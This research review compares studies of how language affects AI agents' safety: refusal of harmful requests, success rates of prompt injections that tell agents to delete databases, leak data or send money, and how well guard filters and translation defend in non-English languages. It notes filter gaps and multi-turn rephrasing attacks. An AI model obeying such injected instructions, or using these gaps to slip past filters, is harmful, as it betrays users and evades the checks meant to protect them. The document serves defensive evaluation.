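A later study gives stronger evidence of weaker refusals. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help with it. They recorded whether the model fetched the page and, if so, whether the model's answer was harmful. The low-resource languages were Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

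| Models | Fetched: English | Fetched: Chinese and Hindi | Fetched: low-resource | Harmful after fetching: English | Harmful: Chinese and Hindi | Harmful: low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four small open models | 62% | 76% | 92% | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Two larger open models | 33% | 41% | 40% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| Four commercial models | 39% | 44% | 71% | 47% | 67% | 61% |

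On average, models fetched the page for 47% of harmful requests in English and 67% in the other languages. The commercial models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo, so a general increase in tool use doesn't explain the difference. Models both fetched the page and gave a harmful answer for 18% of harmful requests in English and between 28% and 55% in the other languages.

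The small models fetched far more pages in the low-resource languages, but a smaller share of their answers after fetching were harmful, mostly because they didn't understand the requests. In a separate test, they could summarise 99% of the harmful goals in English, but only 10% to 48% in each of the four low-resource languages. Even so, a larger share of requests ended in a harmful answer in Hindi, Swahili and Haitian Creole than in English, because the models fetched so many more pages. This supports the view that weak language skills can partly offset weak refusals.

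Translating the system instructions and tool descriptions, with everything else unchanged, raised the commercial models' fetch rate for harmful requests by another 6 to 12 points. An agent that runs entirely in Hindi could therefore be less safe than one that receives Hindi requests but has English instructions.

These results conflict with STING's less than they seem to. In Chinese and Hindi, which both studies tested, the commercial models' fetch rate rose by only about 5 points. The big increase came in languages such as Igbo and Lao, and STING tested no languages with so little data. Nawal and colleagues also gave each model a single request, while STING's attacker could send up to 100 messages. Repeated attempts may overcome refusals in English too, leaving a smaller gap between languages.

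The difference may also have other causes. Fetching a page is much easier than completing an AgentHarm task, so weak tool use would rarely prevent it. The two studies also tested different models. The fetching study included older ones such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and developers have since released newer models than any in either study. No native speakers checked the translated requests, and the size of the increase depended partly on which model translated them. For Igbo, however, the fetch rate still rose by 23 points when Nawal and colleagues kept only the requests that automated judges rated as faithful translations.

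## Injected instructions and agents working in other languages

An agent has to ignore an injected instruction because of where it came from, even if the instruction is harmless. Tests that use harmful requests therefore don't show how well agents resist injections in different languages.

In MAPS, Hofman and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 32.7% in English and 47.3% on average in eleven other languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found no consistent pattern in the safety institutes' *International Joint Testing Exercise*, but only about a quarter of its tasks seem to have involved an injection.

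### The security test in MAPS

The security part of MAPS comes from *Agent Security Bench*, in which Zhang and colleagues set up ten agents with different jobs, such as system administrator, financial analyst and medical adviser. Each agent has five ordinary user tasks. The attacker adds tools to the agent's toolkit, for example through a marketplace for third-party tools, and injects an instruction to use one of them.

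The user might ask the system administrator agent to patch outdated software, while the injected instruction is to delete a customer database using a named tool. The attack succeeds if the agent calls that tool, which only simulates the deletion.

This fixed check needs no LLM judge. The injected instruction is also easy to follow, because the tools take no parameters and the agent only has to pick the one named. In the original English tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 8% of the ordinary tasks but followed 98% of direct injections. An agent that does poorly on ordinary tasks in Hindi may therefore still be able to do what an attacker wants.

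Hofman and colleagues used both direct injections, in which someone tampers with the user's own prompt, and indirect ones, but their main results combine the two. Across the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested in English, direct injections succeeded 73% of the time on average and indirect ones 28%. For Qwen 2 7B, a small open model that also appears in MAPS, the rates were 55% and 9%. An even mix would give about 32%, but Qwen's English rate in MAPS is 48%. The MAPS figures may therefore mostly reflect direct injections, though different attack wording could also have raised the rate. Either way, they are weaker evidence about indirect injections, such as those in a stranger's email, than they first appear.

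### What was translated

Hofman and colleagues describe the adversarial prompts as unchanged in one part of their paper and as translated in another, so it is hard to tell which text they translated for the security tasks.

MAPS seems to have translated the attacks. It has 400 translated security tasks, which matches the 400 attack instructions in *Agent Security Bench* rather than the 50 user tasks. The guide for translation checkers also describes these tasks as probing unsafe or manipulative instructions, which fits the attacks but not requests to patch software.

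Both statements could be true if the translation changed only part of each attack. Zhang and colleagues build an injection from an attack instruction and a standard frame, such as a statement that the agent has finished its earlier task. Hofman and colleagues may have translated the instruction and kept the frame in English. Many of the attacks would then be code-switched, with an English frame around a Korean instruction.

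It is less clear whether Hofman and colleagues also translated the user's task. If they left it in English, the agent saw a foreign-language instruction in an otherwise English prompt, and MAPS measures the effect of the injection language. Otherwise, it measures the effect of changing the task and injection languages together. They group the security tasks with those that have a high proportion of translated text. This is weak evidence that they translated more than one sentence, because a long attack instruction next to a short user task could produce the same proportion.

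### Results by language

The main results are for GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Hofman and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen 2 7B:

| Attack success rate | GPT-5-mini | Qwen 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 32.7% | 48.2% |
| Italian | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| Spanish | 39.2% | 57.6% |
| Russian | 39.5% | 61.5% |
| German | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Hebrew | 40.5% | 57.1% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 51.6% |
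| Korean | 53.0% | 57.0% |
| Hindi | 55.0% | 63.3% |
| Japanese | 56.0% | 48.9% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 57.0% | 63.8% |
| Chinese | 58.7% | 44.7% |

GPT-5-mini was less safe in all eleven other languages than in English, and the average difference of 14.6 points is too large to put down to chance. With 400 attacks per language, each rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the differences for Italian and Spanish are borderline when considered individually.

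Training data does little to explain how the other languages rank. Portuguese and Spanish are closely related and both have plenty of text, yet their rates differ by 18 points. Chinese was GPT-5-mini's worst language but Qwen's best, and German was Qwen's worst but among the better ones for GPT-5-mini. Across the eleven languages, the correlation between the two models is about −0.3, so one model's weak languages don't help predict the other's.

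Hofman and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rates in Chinese and Japanese to its strong training in those languages. That is plausible for Chinese, since a Chinese company developed Qwen. It is less convincing as a general rule, because Qwen's rate in Arabic was also well below its average.

The check with a second model supports the main finding, but less firmly than the table suggests. The appendix contains another set of security results, apparently from an earlier run with Qwen 2. In that set, the English rate is 53.4% and the average of ten other languages is 59.3%, a difference of 6 points instead of 9. Arabic and Japanese are slightly safer than English. Repeated runs in that set differ by less than 2 points in any language, so the 5-point difference in the English rate between the two sets must come from a change in the set-up, not run-to-run variation.

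Bad translations probably don't explain the overall difference. Bilingual reviewers checked 60 security translations in each of ten languages and judged 97% of them usable, but they did not rate Chinese, the language in which GPT-5-mini did worst. Small changes in wording are harder to rule out as a cause, since a translation can soften a threatening instruction while keeping its meaning. Translating the prompts back into English before the agent read them still left the average at 40.4%, well above the original English rate.

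These results concern the agent as it comes, without added defences, so they don't give a transfer gap.

### Possible reasons for the difference

One explanation is that agents understand less outside English and lose track of what the user wanted. MAPS contains some evidence for this, but none of it comes from the security tasks.

Hofman and colleagues studied the first step of an agent's work, turning an instruction into a plan. For tasks that an agent had solved in English but failed in every other language, they used a model that scores similarity of meaning to compare the plans with the English instruction. The English plan was closest to the instruction in 85.7% of cases for an agent answering general research questions, but in only 25% for a coding agent. The research agent also lost more accuracy outside English, about 12 points compared with about 1 for the coding agent.

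They conclude that agents cope better with other languages when their first plan stays the same. The comparison is somewhat biased towards that result because it includes only tasks where English succeeded and everything else failed, so the English plan had a good chance of being the best one. An English plan may also score as closer to an English instruction simply because both are in English. The coding agent's low figure suggests that sharing a language doesn't fully explain the scores, unless that agent planned in English whatever language it received.

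Even if the explanation is right for lost accuracy, the same problem could either weaken or improve security. An agent with a vague plan might be easier to divert, or it might do the attacker's task badly too. The planning analysis covers neither possibility.

The unified test, in which GPT-5-mini ran all four parts of MAPS, allows a rough check. If poor understanding made agents easier to hijack, injections should succeed most in the languages where GPT-5-mini does worst on the general research questions. If it protected them, the reverse should hold. The correlation across the eleven languages is about 0.02, which is no relationship at all:

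| GPT-5-mini | Research questions answered correctly | Injections followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| Hebrew | 49.7% | 40.5% |
| Spanish | 43.3% | 39.2% |
| Korean | 43.0% | 53.0% |

But this model reads all eleven languages quite well, and its scores range only from 43% to 51%. The check can't show what would happen in a language the model barely understands.

Another explanation is that agents refuse less often outside English. Some of the attack instructions are openly destructive, such as deleting a database, and an agent might refuse those for their content alone, while others are innocuous, such as correcting errors in a company's accounts. Zhang and colleagues label every instruction as aggressive or non-aggressive, so anyone with the individual results could test this explanation. If the increase appears only for aggressive instructions, weaker refusals are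 the likely cause. If it is just as large for non-aggressive ones, the agent is worse at ignoring instructions from outsiders.

Qwen's refusals seem too rare to explain all of the increase in its attack success rate, which rose by 17 points in German. In the original English tests, Qwen refused about 8% of direct injections and 6% of indirect ones. If it had stopped refusing in German and obeyed all of those instructions instead, the rate would have risen by about 8 points at most. The original tests used a different mix of attacks, so this estimate is approximate, but it suggests that Qwen also became less likely to ignore instructions it wouldn't have refused.

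### Injections in the institutes' exercise

The institutes' exercise tested the same two agents on all the kinds of task. It included openly harmful requests, harmless requests where a tool returned an injected instruction, and harmless requests that were vague or risky, such as sending a file to one of several people with the same name. The injected instructions, placed in files, web pages and social media profiles, were to pass on private data or send the user's money to someone else.

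Of the 156 tasks per language, 13 came from AgentDojo and 25 from InjecAgent, which both test indirect injection. Translators worked on both the tasks and the tools, and software translated the system instructions, so most of what the agent read was in the user's language. This setup is much closer to a fully Hindi product than MAPS is.

Overall pass rates, by human verdict, were low:

| | Lowest language | Highest language | Mean |
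| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A (larger, closed) | 33% | 57% | 46% |
| Model B (smaller, open) | 14% | 35% | 23% |

When Seah and colleagues combined the models' results, English had a slight advantage, at about 40%, but this came from Model A and didn't hold for Model B. The gap between the models was widest in English and narrower in Mandarin and French.

These rates mostly measure how the agents handled harmful requests, which made up 93 of the 156 tasks, rather than prompt injection. The English results allow a rough estimate for the other 63 tasks, which combine injections with vague requests. The agents refused 49% and 33% of the harmful requests, or 41% on average. Since the overall English rate was about 40%, they must have passed roughly 39% of the other tasks, so they did no better when the user was innocent.

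Many of those failures weren't dangerous, though. An agent failed if it refused the user's harmless task, just as it did if it obeyed the attacker. This is reasonable if the aim is a useful and safe assistant, but it means that a low pass rate can come from excessive caution. Technical breakdowns also lowered the pass rate, because it was calculated over all tasks, including any runs that reviewers marked as impossible to assess. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in some failure of execution.

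An invented example shows how this can distort a comparison between languages. Suppose an agent attempts 40 injection tasks in each of two languages:

| | English | Telugu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys the injection | 10 | 5 |
| Refuses the harmless task | 0 | 8 |
| Breaks down | 0 | 7 |
| Passes | 30 | 20 |
| Pass rate | 75% | 50% |

The agent obeys the attacker half as often in Telugu, but its pass rate is 25 points lower.

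Agents also passed some tests too easily, because they copied the injection as ordinary text without treating it as a command. Seah and colleagues took this as a sign that the injections needed to be more realistic. A few agents identified the test as a simulation. One submitted an application with a fake identity while warning that such simulations should be used responsibly.

The exercise's biggest limitation is its small sample. With 38 injection tasks and one run of each, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points, so an increase as large as the one in MAPS could easily go unnoticed. The exercise therefore doesn't contradict MAPS, even though its overall conclusion sounds different.

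Translation added further noise. The institutes produced about 1,000 translated tools, and sometimes a name was changed in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up. The agent then failed for reasons unrelated to safety or its language skills.

The exercise also shows why MAPS's fixed check matters. Two LLM judges assessed the same runs, and one judge's verdicts differed from the human ones in 15–36% of cases and the other's in 23–41%, depending on the language. The highest disagreement rate in the institutes' earlier test of chat models was 18.9%. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter, so a single correction for all languages wouldn't work.

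Agents are harder to judge partly because the judge has to follow a series of actions. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people counted it as a failure, but some judges let it pass. The judges also had to work out whether each task was harmful, and in one case they mistook a request to move money out of stolen accounts for a harmless one. The French team wrote an alternative prompt that left out this step, since the testers already knew which tasks were harmful.

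### Why MAPS and STING give different answers

MAPS found a clear increase outside English, while STING found no consistent one. The tests differ in almost every respect:

| | MAPS, security part | STING |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | Injected instruction | The user's own harmful request |
| Translated | Probably the attack instruction; tools stay in English | The attacker's messages; tools adapted to each language |
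| Attempts | A fixed attack | Up to ten plans of up to ten turns, adapted to the agent's replies |
| Success | The agent calls the attacker's tool | Judges find that a plan reached its last step |
| Other languages | Eleven, none with very little data | Six, including Urdu and Telugu |
| Models | GPT-5-mini, Qwen 2 7B | GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Next, Gemini 3 Flash |

The two tests disagree even in Chinese and Hindi, the languages they share, so the choice of languages can't be the main reason. In Chinese, GPT-5-mini's attack success rate was 26 points above its English rate, while none of the three models in STING differed from English by more than about 2 points. In Hindi, GPT-5-mini was 22 points worse than in English and Qwen 2 was 15 points worse, while the models in STING ranged from 2 points better to 9 points worse.

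Repeated attempts could hide a difference between languages in STING's final success rates, but its hazard ratios avoid this problem. GPT-5-mini was about 1.8 times as likely to follow an injection in Chinese as in English. An effect of that size is unlikely for any of STING's three models, even on a single plan, because the 95% intervals for their Chinese hazard ratios have upper limits of 1.20, 1.38 and 1.29. The evidence for Hindi is less clear, since GPT-5-mini's ratio of about 1.7 is within the interval for GPT-5.1 but outside those for the other two models.

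This doesn't rule out an effect from the number of turns, because one plan in STING can contain ten messages. An attacker who rephrases a refused request several times may eventually get an agent to comply in English, even if it would have complied sooner in Hindi. To test this, researchers would need to compare the agent's responses across languages after only the first message.

The disagreement could also arise partly because the attacks require different things of the agent. An agent in MAPS only has to call one named tool, while an agent in STING has to complete a chain of steps. If agents were less capable outside English, attacks would succeed less often in STING and almost as often in MAPS. But the agents in STING did harmless tasks about equally well in every language, so this probably explains only a small part of the disagreement.

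The remaining explanations are the kind of attack and the choice of models, and the data can't separate them because no model appears in both tests. Perhaps agents have learned to refuse harmful requests in many languages but to ignore injected commands mainly in English. Or perhaps GPT-5-mini and Qwen 2 7B are worse outside English than the models in STING, which are larger or newer. Running GPT-5.1 on the MAPS security tasks would be an inexpensive test, since the tasks are public and need no judge. If its rate stayed level across languages, the difference would lie in the models, but if it rose by 15 points, the kind of attack would be the more likely cause.

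The institutes gave the same agents both harmful requests and injections in the same languages, which is the right design for this question. The exercise would need several hundred injection tasks per language to answer it.

### Varying the language of the injection alone

To find out which language works best for an injection, researchers would have to vary the injection language alone, once in an English mailbox and once in a Hindi one. The results might look like this (invented numbers):

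| Attack success rate | English injection | Hindi injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English mailbox | 30% | 20% |
| Hindi mailbox | 20% | 35% |

The full table shows that the attacker does best by writing in the victim's language. Researchers who translated only the injection would compare 30% with 20% and conclude that Hindi attacks are weaker, while those who translated everything would compare 30% with 35% and conclude that Hindi makes little difference. The opposite pattern is also possible, with foreign-language commands succeeding because the agent's training never covered them. The MAPS comparison may run along the top row or between opposite corners, depending on whether Hofman and colleagues translated the user's task.

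Such a test should also include a language that the model reads poorly. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that MAPS lacks extremely low-resource languages, which leaves open whether poor comprehension protects an agent from injections. Comparing models in English, Zhang and colleagues found that attack success first rises with an agent's ability and then falls, as the most capable models refuse more. By analogy, injections might succeed less often in languages where an agent is weak. But GPT-3.5 Turbo performed poorly at ordinary tasks and still followed almost every direct injection, so a weak agent isn't necessarily safe.

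As a control, researchers could have the user ask for the same tool in the same language as the injection. This would help to distinguish an agent that resists an injection from one that doesn't understand it. Suppose that in Amharic an agent calls the tool for 40% of the user's requests and 20% of the injections, or half as often. In English, it might call the tool for 98% of the user's requests and 30% of the injections, or just under a third as often. In this example, the agent obeys fewer injections in Amharic but is worse at telling the attacker from the user. The control should use the innocuous instructions, because an agent might rightly refuse to delete a database whoever asks.

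These studies measure how agents respond to attacks that researchers prepared, not which languages attackers choose. GPT-4 generated the attack instructions in *Agent Security Bench*, Hofman and colleagues translated the tasks with software, and the institutes adapted theirs mostly from public test sets. Real emails and web pages may contain quite a different mix of languages.

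## Text filters and translation placed in front of the model

The agents in MAPS and in STING's main tests had no defence beyond their own training. A company can add a defence without changing the model, either by checking text with a filter before the agent reads it or by translating the text into English first. Several companies sell filters and list the languages they cover, but tests of how well they work in each language are much rarer.

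### How a guard classifier works

A guard classifier scores how closely a piece of text, such as an email, resembles an attack. If the score reaches a threshold, the software around the classifier blocks the text or warns the agent about it.

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a simple threshold setting, in which customers choose whether to act only on text with a high likelihood of being an attack, or also on text with a medium or low likelihood. Because of this trade-off, a fair comparison of filters fixes the false-alarm rate, often at 1%, and reports the share of attacks each filter catches.

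Developers make most guard classifiers by taking a language model already trained on general text and training it further on examples of attacks and harmless messages. If the general text was in many languages, the model tends to represent sentences with the same meaning in different languages similarly, so what it learns from English attacks can partly carry over to Hindi.

The match between languages isn't exact, though, so a Hindi attack may get a lower score than its English original. Suppose an English injection scores 0.93 and its Hindi translation 0.70 (invented numbers). With a threshold of 0.80, chosen on English data, the filter misses the Hindi version. If harmless Hindi emails also score lower than harmless English ones, the operator can fix this by setting a lower threshold for Hindi. But if many harmless Hindi emails score 0.70 too, no threshold will separate them from the attack,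 and the classifier needs training on Hindi data.

Meta's open classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, shows how much the starting model matters. It comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, and only the larger starts from a multilingual model. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* reports each model's AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text. The larger model's AUC is 0.998 in English and 0.995 on multilingual data, while the smaller model's falls from 0.995 to 0.942. Meta's *Prompt Guard* suggests using the smaller model when an application handles only English.

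An AUC as high as 0.995 doesn't guarantee that a filter is useful at a low false-alarm rate. The first version of Prompt Guard had an English AUC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of English attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The larger new model catches 97.5% in English, but Meta gives no matching figure for other languages.

### Languages covered by four products

These are the languages that the makers name for detecting prompt attacks:

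| Product | Languages | What the maker did in them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai | Tested |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish | Trained and tested |
| Google Model Armor | Chinese (Mandarin), English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish | Tested |
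| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Standard tier | 17 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese | Tuned and tested |
| | More than 60 others, including Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Urdu | Tested only |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Classic tier | English, French, Spanish | Tuned and tested |

The only languages that all four companies name are English and five other western European ones. Meta says it trained the larger Prompt Guard 2 model on both English and non-English attacks.

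Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* and Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* say the filters can work in other languages, but quality may vary. Microsoft also tells customers to do their own testing. Google named its nine languages in June 2025 and made a newer version of its filter the default in September 2026.

AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns more bluntly that guardrails are ineffective in unsupported languages. Its list for prompt attacks is the longest of the four but omits some of the languages in which attackers had the most success in earlier studies, including Zulu, Igbo and Lao. All three appear in Amazon's separate, longer list for "denied topics" (subjects a customer tells the product to block), as does Hindi in Latin letters, which the prompt-attack list also omits. An operator who read only the denied-topics list might wrongly conclude that the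 product screens for injections in Zulu.

Lists of supported languages also provide little information about how well a filter works in each language. Amazon's page gives no detection rates, and Meta combines its non-English results into one score.

A filter's settings can matter as much as its training. Model Armor used to skip a request if the customer had specified one language and the software detected another, so an English injection sent to a mailbox set to Hindi could have gone unchecked. According to Google Cloud, since a change in 2026 the filter evaluates the text in the language the customer specified. This closes the loophole, but Google Cloud doesn't say in its notes how well the filter copes when the specified language is wrong, as it often would be in a mailbox that receives mail in several languages.

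### Two filters against STING's attacks

Talokar and colleagues added two filters to the Qwen3-Next agent and repeated their STING attacks, with up to five plans for each prompt. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model checked the attacker's messages. OpenAI's moderation service, which looks for harmful content, checked both the attacker's messages and the agent's replies. The table shows how much each filter reduced the AgentHarm score, as a share of the score without it:

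| | English | Chinese | French | Ukrainian | Hindi | Urdu | Telugu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 12.5% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 10.8% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.4% |

Prompt Guard 2 reduced the score by 3.8% in English and by 0.7% on average in the other six languages. A filter that removes under 4% of the harm barely works in any language, so the difference is only weak evidence that it works better in English. On the two other agents that *Helpful to a Fault* tested with Prompt Guard 2, the filter reduced the score by at most 1.5% in any language, and on GPT-5.1 it did slightly better in Telugu than in English.

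The weak result probably reflects the attacks more than the language. Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to flag explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. STING's attacker plays an innocent-looking character and asks for one small step at a time, so its messages often contain no such attempt. In Meta's test on AgentDojo's English injections, the same model prevented 81.2% of attacks and reduced completed tasks by 3%. Testing Prompt Guard 2 on translated AgentDojo injections would be a much better way to measure whether it works in other languages.

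Even that would be an incomplete test of injections. Meta dropped the first version's category for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, because it found the category too broad to be useful. A stranger's email that politely asks the agent to forward some documents may therefore count as harmless in every language, as long as it doesn't mention the agent's existing instructions.

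The moderation results look more like a real gap. The service's effect shrank from 12.5% in English to 2.4% in Telugu, a transfer gap of about 10 percentage points. Apart from French, where the service did best, the decline roughly followed how much training data each language has. Talokar and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures and tested the service on only one agent. The service also failed to prevent most of the harm in English, and a short safety instruction in the agent's prompt did much better.

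Neither filter raised many false alarms. Prompt Guard 2 flagged only two harmless English prompts and had no effect on harmless tasks in the other languages. Talokar and colleagues left Llama Guard, another of Meta's classifiers, out of the comparison after it rejected 47.2% of harmless prompts in a preliminary test.

### A detector for English and Bangla

In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) built a detector specifically for indirect injections in two languages. They inserted attack instructions at the start, middle or end of emails, tables, code and other texts, then machine-translated everything into Bangla. The test set contained different categories of attack from the training set.

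The detector has two parts. One is a small language model that they fine-tuned to recognise injections. The other uses word statistics, which here means counting short sequences of characters and giving more weight to those that are common in one text but rare in the others. Each part produces a probability that the text contains an injection, and the detector combines them:

p = α × p(language model) + (1 − α) × p(word statistics)

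Muhtadi and Tazwar chose the weight α on separate data before the final test. These are the results for both languages together, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published scores:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 98% | 53% | 0.89 |
| Both parts combined | 89% | 11% | 0.92 |
| An English-only model that flagged everything | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |

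Adding word statistics greatly reduced false alarms but increased the number of missed attacks. It also narrowed the F1 gap between English and Bangla from 6.8 points to 5.2.

The last row shows why F1 can be misleading here. The test set contained far more attacks than harmless texts (about ten times as many according to the paper, although its scores fit a ratio of 2.5 to 1). A detector that flags everything therefore gets a high F1, and it treats both languages almost identically. Most messages in a real mailbox are harmless, so an 11% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem, with about 1,100 false warnings for every 10,000 harmless emails.

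Muhtadi and Tazwar then measured the effect on seven language models. When the detector flagged a text, the software added a warning in both languages to the model's instructions but still let it read the text. LLM judges decided whether each attack had succeeded:

| Attack success rate | English: off → on | Share removed | Bangla: off → on | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of seven models | 31.1% → 21.2% | 32% | 26.0% → 20.2% | 22% |
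| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.1% → 10.7% | 74% | 45.0% → 32.7% | 27% |
| Average of the other six | 29.4% → 23.0% | 22% | 22.9% → 18.1% | 21% |

The average transfer gap is about 10 percentage points, but almost all of it comes from one model, Qwen3.5-9B. On the other six models combined, the defence worked about equally well in both languages. Even on Qwen3.5-9B, the improvement was partly illusory, because the share of attacks in which the model both resisted the injection and finished the user's task fell from 19% to 2%.

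The detector caught 89% of attacks, yet attack success fell by only a third or less on average. Many models must have followed the injection despite the warning. Blocking flagged texts would stop more attacks but would also remove 11% of the harmless texts.

Muhtadi and Tazwar did not test the detector in a language missing from its training, or against an attacker who rewrites a message until it gets through. They say it could be extended to other languages, since the translation software covers more than 200. But it would need new training data for each one. Statistics about sequences of Bangla characters would be useless for Amharic, which has a different script. The detector may also have learned to recognise odd wording that machine-translated attacks share, so it could do worse on injections that Bangla speakers write themselves.

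### Comparing messages with known attacks

A different kind of filter looks for messages that mean roughly the same as a known attack. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, collected 13,811 English attack prompts into a fixed list, the codebook. A multilingual embedding model turns each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers even if they are in different languages. The filter does the same with each new message and finds the closest match in the codebook:

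s(x) = the highest similarity between message x and any prompt in the codebook

It blocks the message if s(x) reaches the threshold. The filter needs no training of its own, and nobody has to translate the codebook.

Alanova and colleagues tried this on four English test sets and on machine translations of them into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. This is the share of attacks that the filter caught when they set the threshold in each language to allow about 1% false alarms (the translations are from Google Translate):

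| Test set | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injections from the same collection as the codebook | 25.6% | 22.2% | 22.8% | 21.1% |
| Injections from another collection | 91.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% | 82.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, varied unsafe requests | 3.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 6.4% |

The filter lost at most 10 percentage points in other languages. The type of attack made a far bigger difference. The filter caught most of the attacks in the second set, which follow standard patterns, but almost none of the varied requests in the fourth, even those in English.

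The threshold also had to be lower in languages other than English. Keeping false alarms near 1% on the first test set required a threshold of 0.79 in English, 0.75 in Russian and Chinese, and 0.74 in Arabic. Translated messages, both harmful and harmless, were evidently less similar to the English codebook. Using the English threshold for every language would miss attacks that the filter could have caught with a lower one.

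Alanova and colleagues also propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages, which they say keeps false alarms close to 1%. Their results on the first test set contradict this. The full codebook flagged 80% of harmless messages in English, 55% in Russian, 52% in Chinese and 46% in Arabic, and a comparison with their other results suggests that these rates come from the 0.66 threshold. This would be an unusual case of a filter producing the most false alarms in English.

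The same problem affects the paper's most impressive result. With the filter in front of three chat models, successful attacks from the first test set fell by 96% on average. Judging by the published counts, only about 4 to 14 of the 500 translated attack prompts got past the filter each time, so it blocked over 97% of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the filter catches only a quarter of attacks, so the 96% reduction must have come with many more false alarms.

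Results from the second test set are more useful because false alarms stayed low. Adding up the three chat models, the filter cut successful attacks as follows:

| | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks, filter off → on | 158 → 17 | 159 → 70 | 149 → 57 | 129 → 51 |
| Share removed | 89% | 56% | 62% | 60% |

The transfer gap is between 27 and 33 percentage points, much larger than the differences in the share of attacks caught. The threshold for the translated messages seems to explain much of the gap. It flagged only 0.1% to 0.3% of harmless messages and caught between 69% and 77% of attacks. Allowing 1% false alarms would have raised the share of attacks caught to between 82% and 88%. The exact figures need some caution because the results for Arabic translations by a second system are identical for two of the three chat models on three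 test sets, which looks like a copying error.

This filter was tested on languages missing from its codebook, which makes it a better test of transfer to new languages than *MIPIAD*. But the embedding model had already been trained on Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which all have plenty of training data. Zulu or Telugu would be a harder test. Alanova and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts to the filter, and they acknowledge that it generalises poorly to rephrased attacks. An attacker with a list of common attack prompts could probably get through by keeping a prompt's aim and changing its approach.

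### Translating everything into English

Research on a related task, detecting toxic language, gives some support for translating text into English before filtering it. Alanova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues, which found that translating text and then classifying it worked better than using multilingual classifiers, especially in low-resource languages.

The best evidence for agents comes from Hofman and colleagues, who tried translation in two ways. In one, software translated every non-English prompt into English before the agent started. In the other, the agent decided whether and how to translate. They used both on the security tasks in MAPS and on its general research questions:

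| | English original | Other languages, no translation | Agent decides | Always translate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | 32.7% | 47.3% | 43.3% | 40.4% |
| Research questions answered correctly | 47.4% | 35.8% | 40.9% | 42.0% |

Forced translation closed about half the gap with English in both security and accuracy. Letting the agent decide whether to translate closed about a quarter of the security gap and 44% of the accuracy gap. Defences don't usually make an agent both safer and more useful, so translation looks attractive on these numbers.

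However, forced translation removed only about 15% of the successful attacks in other languages. Even perfect translation would only lower the attack success rate to the level seen in English, and an agent that follows a third of injections in English isn't safe. Translation can make other defences work better outside English, but it can't replace them.

It is less clear why half the gap remained. Hofman and colleagues think it reflects deeper limits in how agents reason across languages. But after forced translation the agent was reading English, so poor Hindi can't explain why it still followed more injections. The more likely cause is that text translated out of English and back differs from the original. Translation may make an obvious attack sound less suspicious, or remove an unusual phrase that would have helped the model recognise the attack. An attack written in Hindi would be translated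 only once, so the remaining gap might be smaller in practice.

The experiment also didn't test most of what the inbox assistant would need. The data in MAPS stays in English, so the results don't show what happens when software has to translate a mailbox full of Hindi emails, one of which contains a hidden injection.

### Errors, mixed languages and cost

Translation software makes mistakes, and these do more harm when an agent acts on them than when they only appear in a summary. A mistranslated payee or date can send money to the wrong person or on the wrong day. Hofman and colleagues had bilingual reviewers check their translations out of English, and for 5.8% of them the reviewers weren't confident they could answer the task correctly from the translation. Hofman and colleagues kept web addresses, code and equations out of the translation software. An operator would need to do the same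 with email addresses and file names, and to keep the original text so that the agent can search for a file by its Hindi name.

Poor translation can also make attacks more effective. Alanova and colleagues translated the same 500 attack prompts with Google Translate and with M2M100, an open translation model. Without a filter, the chat model Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 12% of the Russian prompts from Google Translate and 43% of those from M2M100. The rate was also higher with M2M100 in Chinese (21%, against 10% with Google Translate) and Arabic (28%, against 7%). The prompts were translated from English, whereas a defence would translate into English, but the results show that the choice of translation software can matter more than the language.

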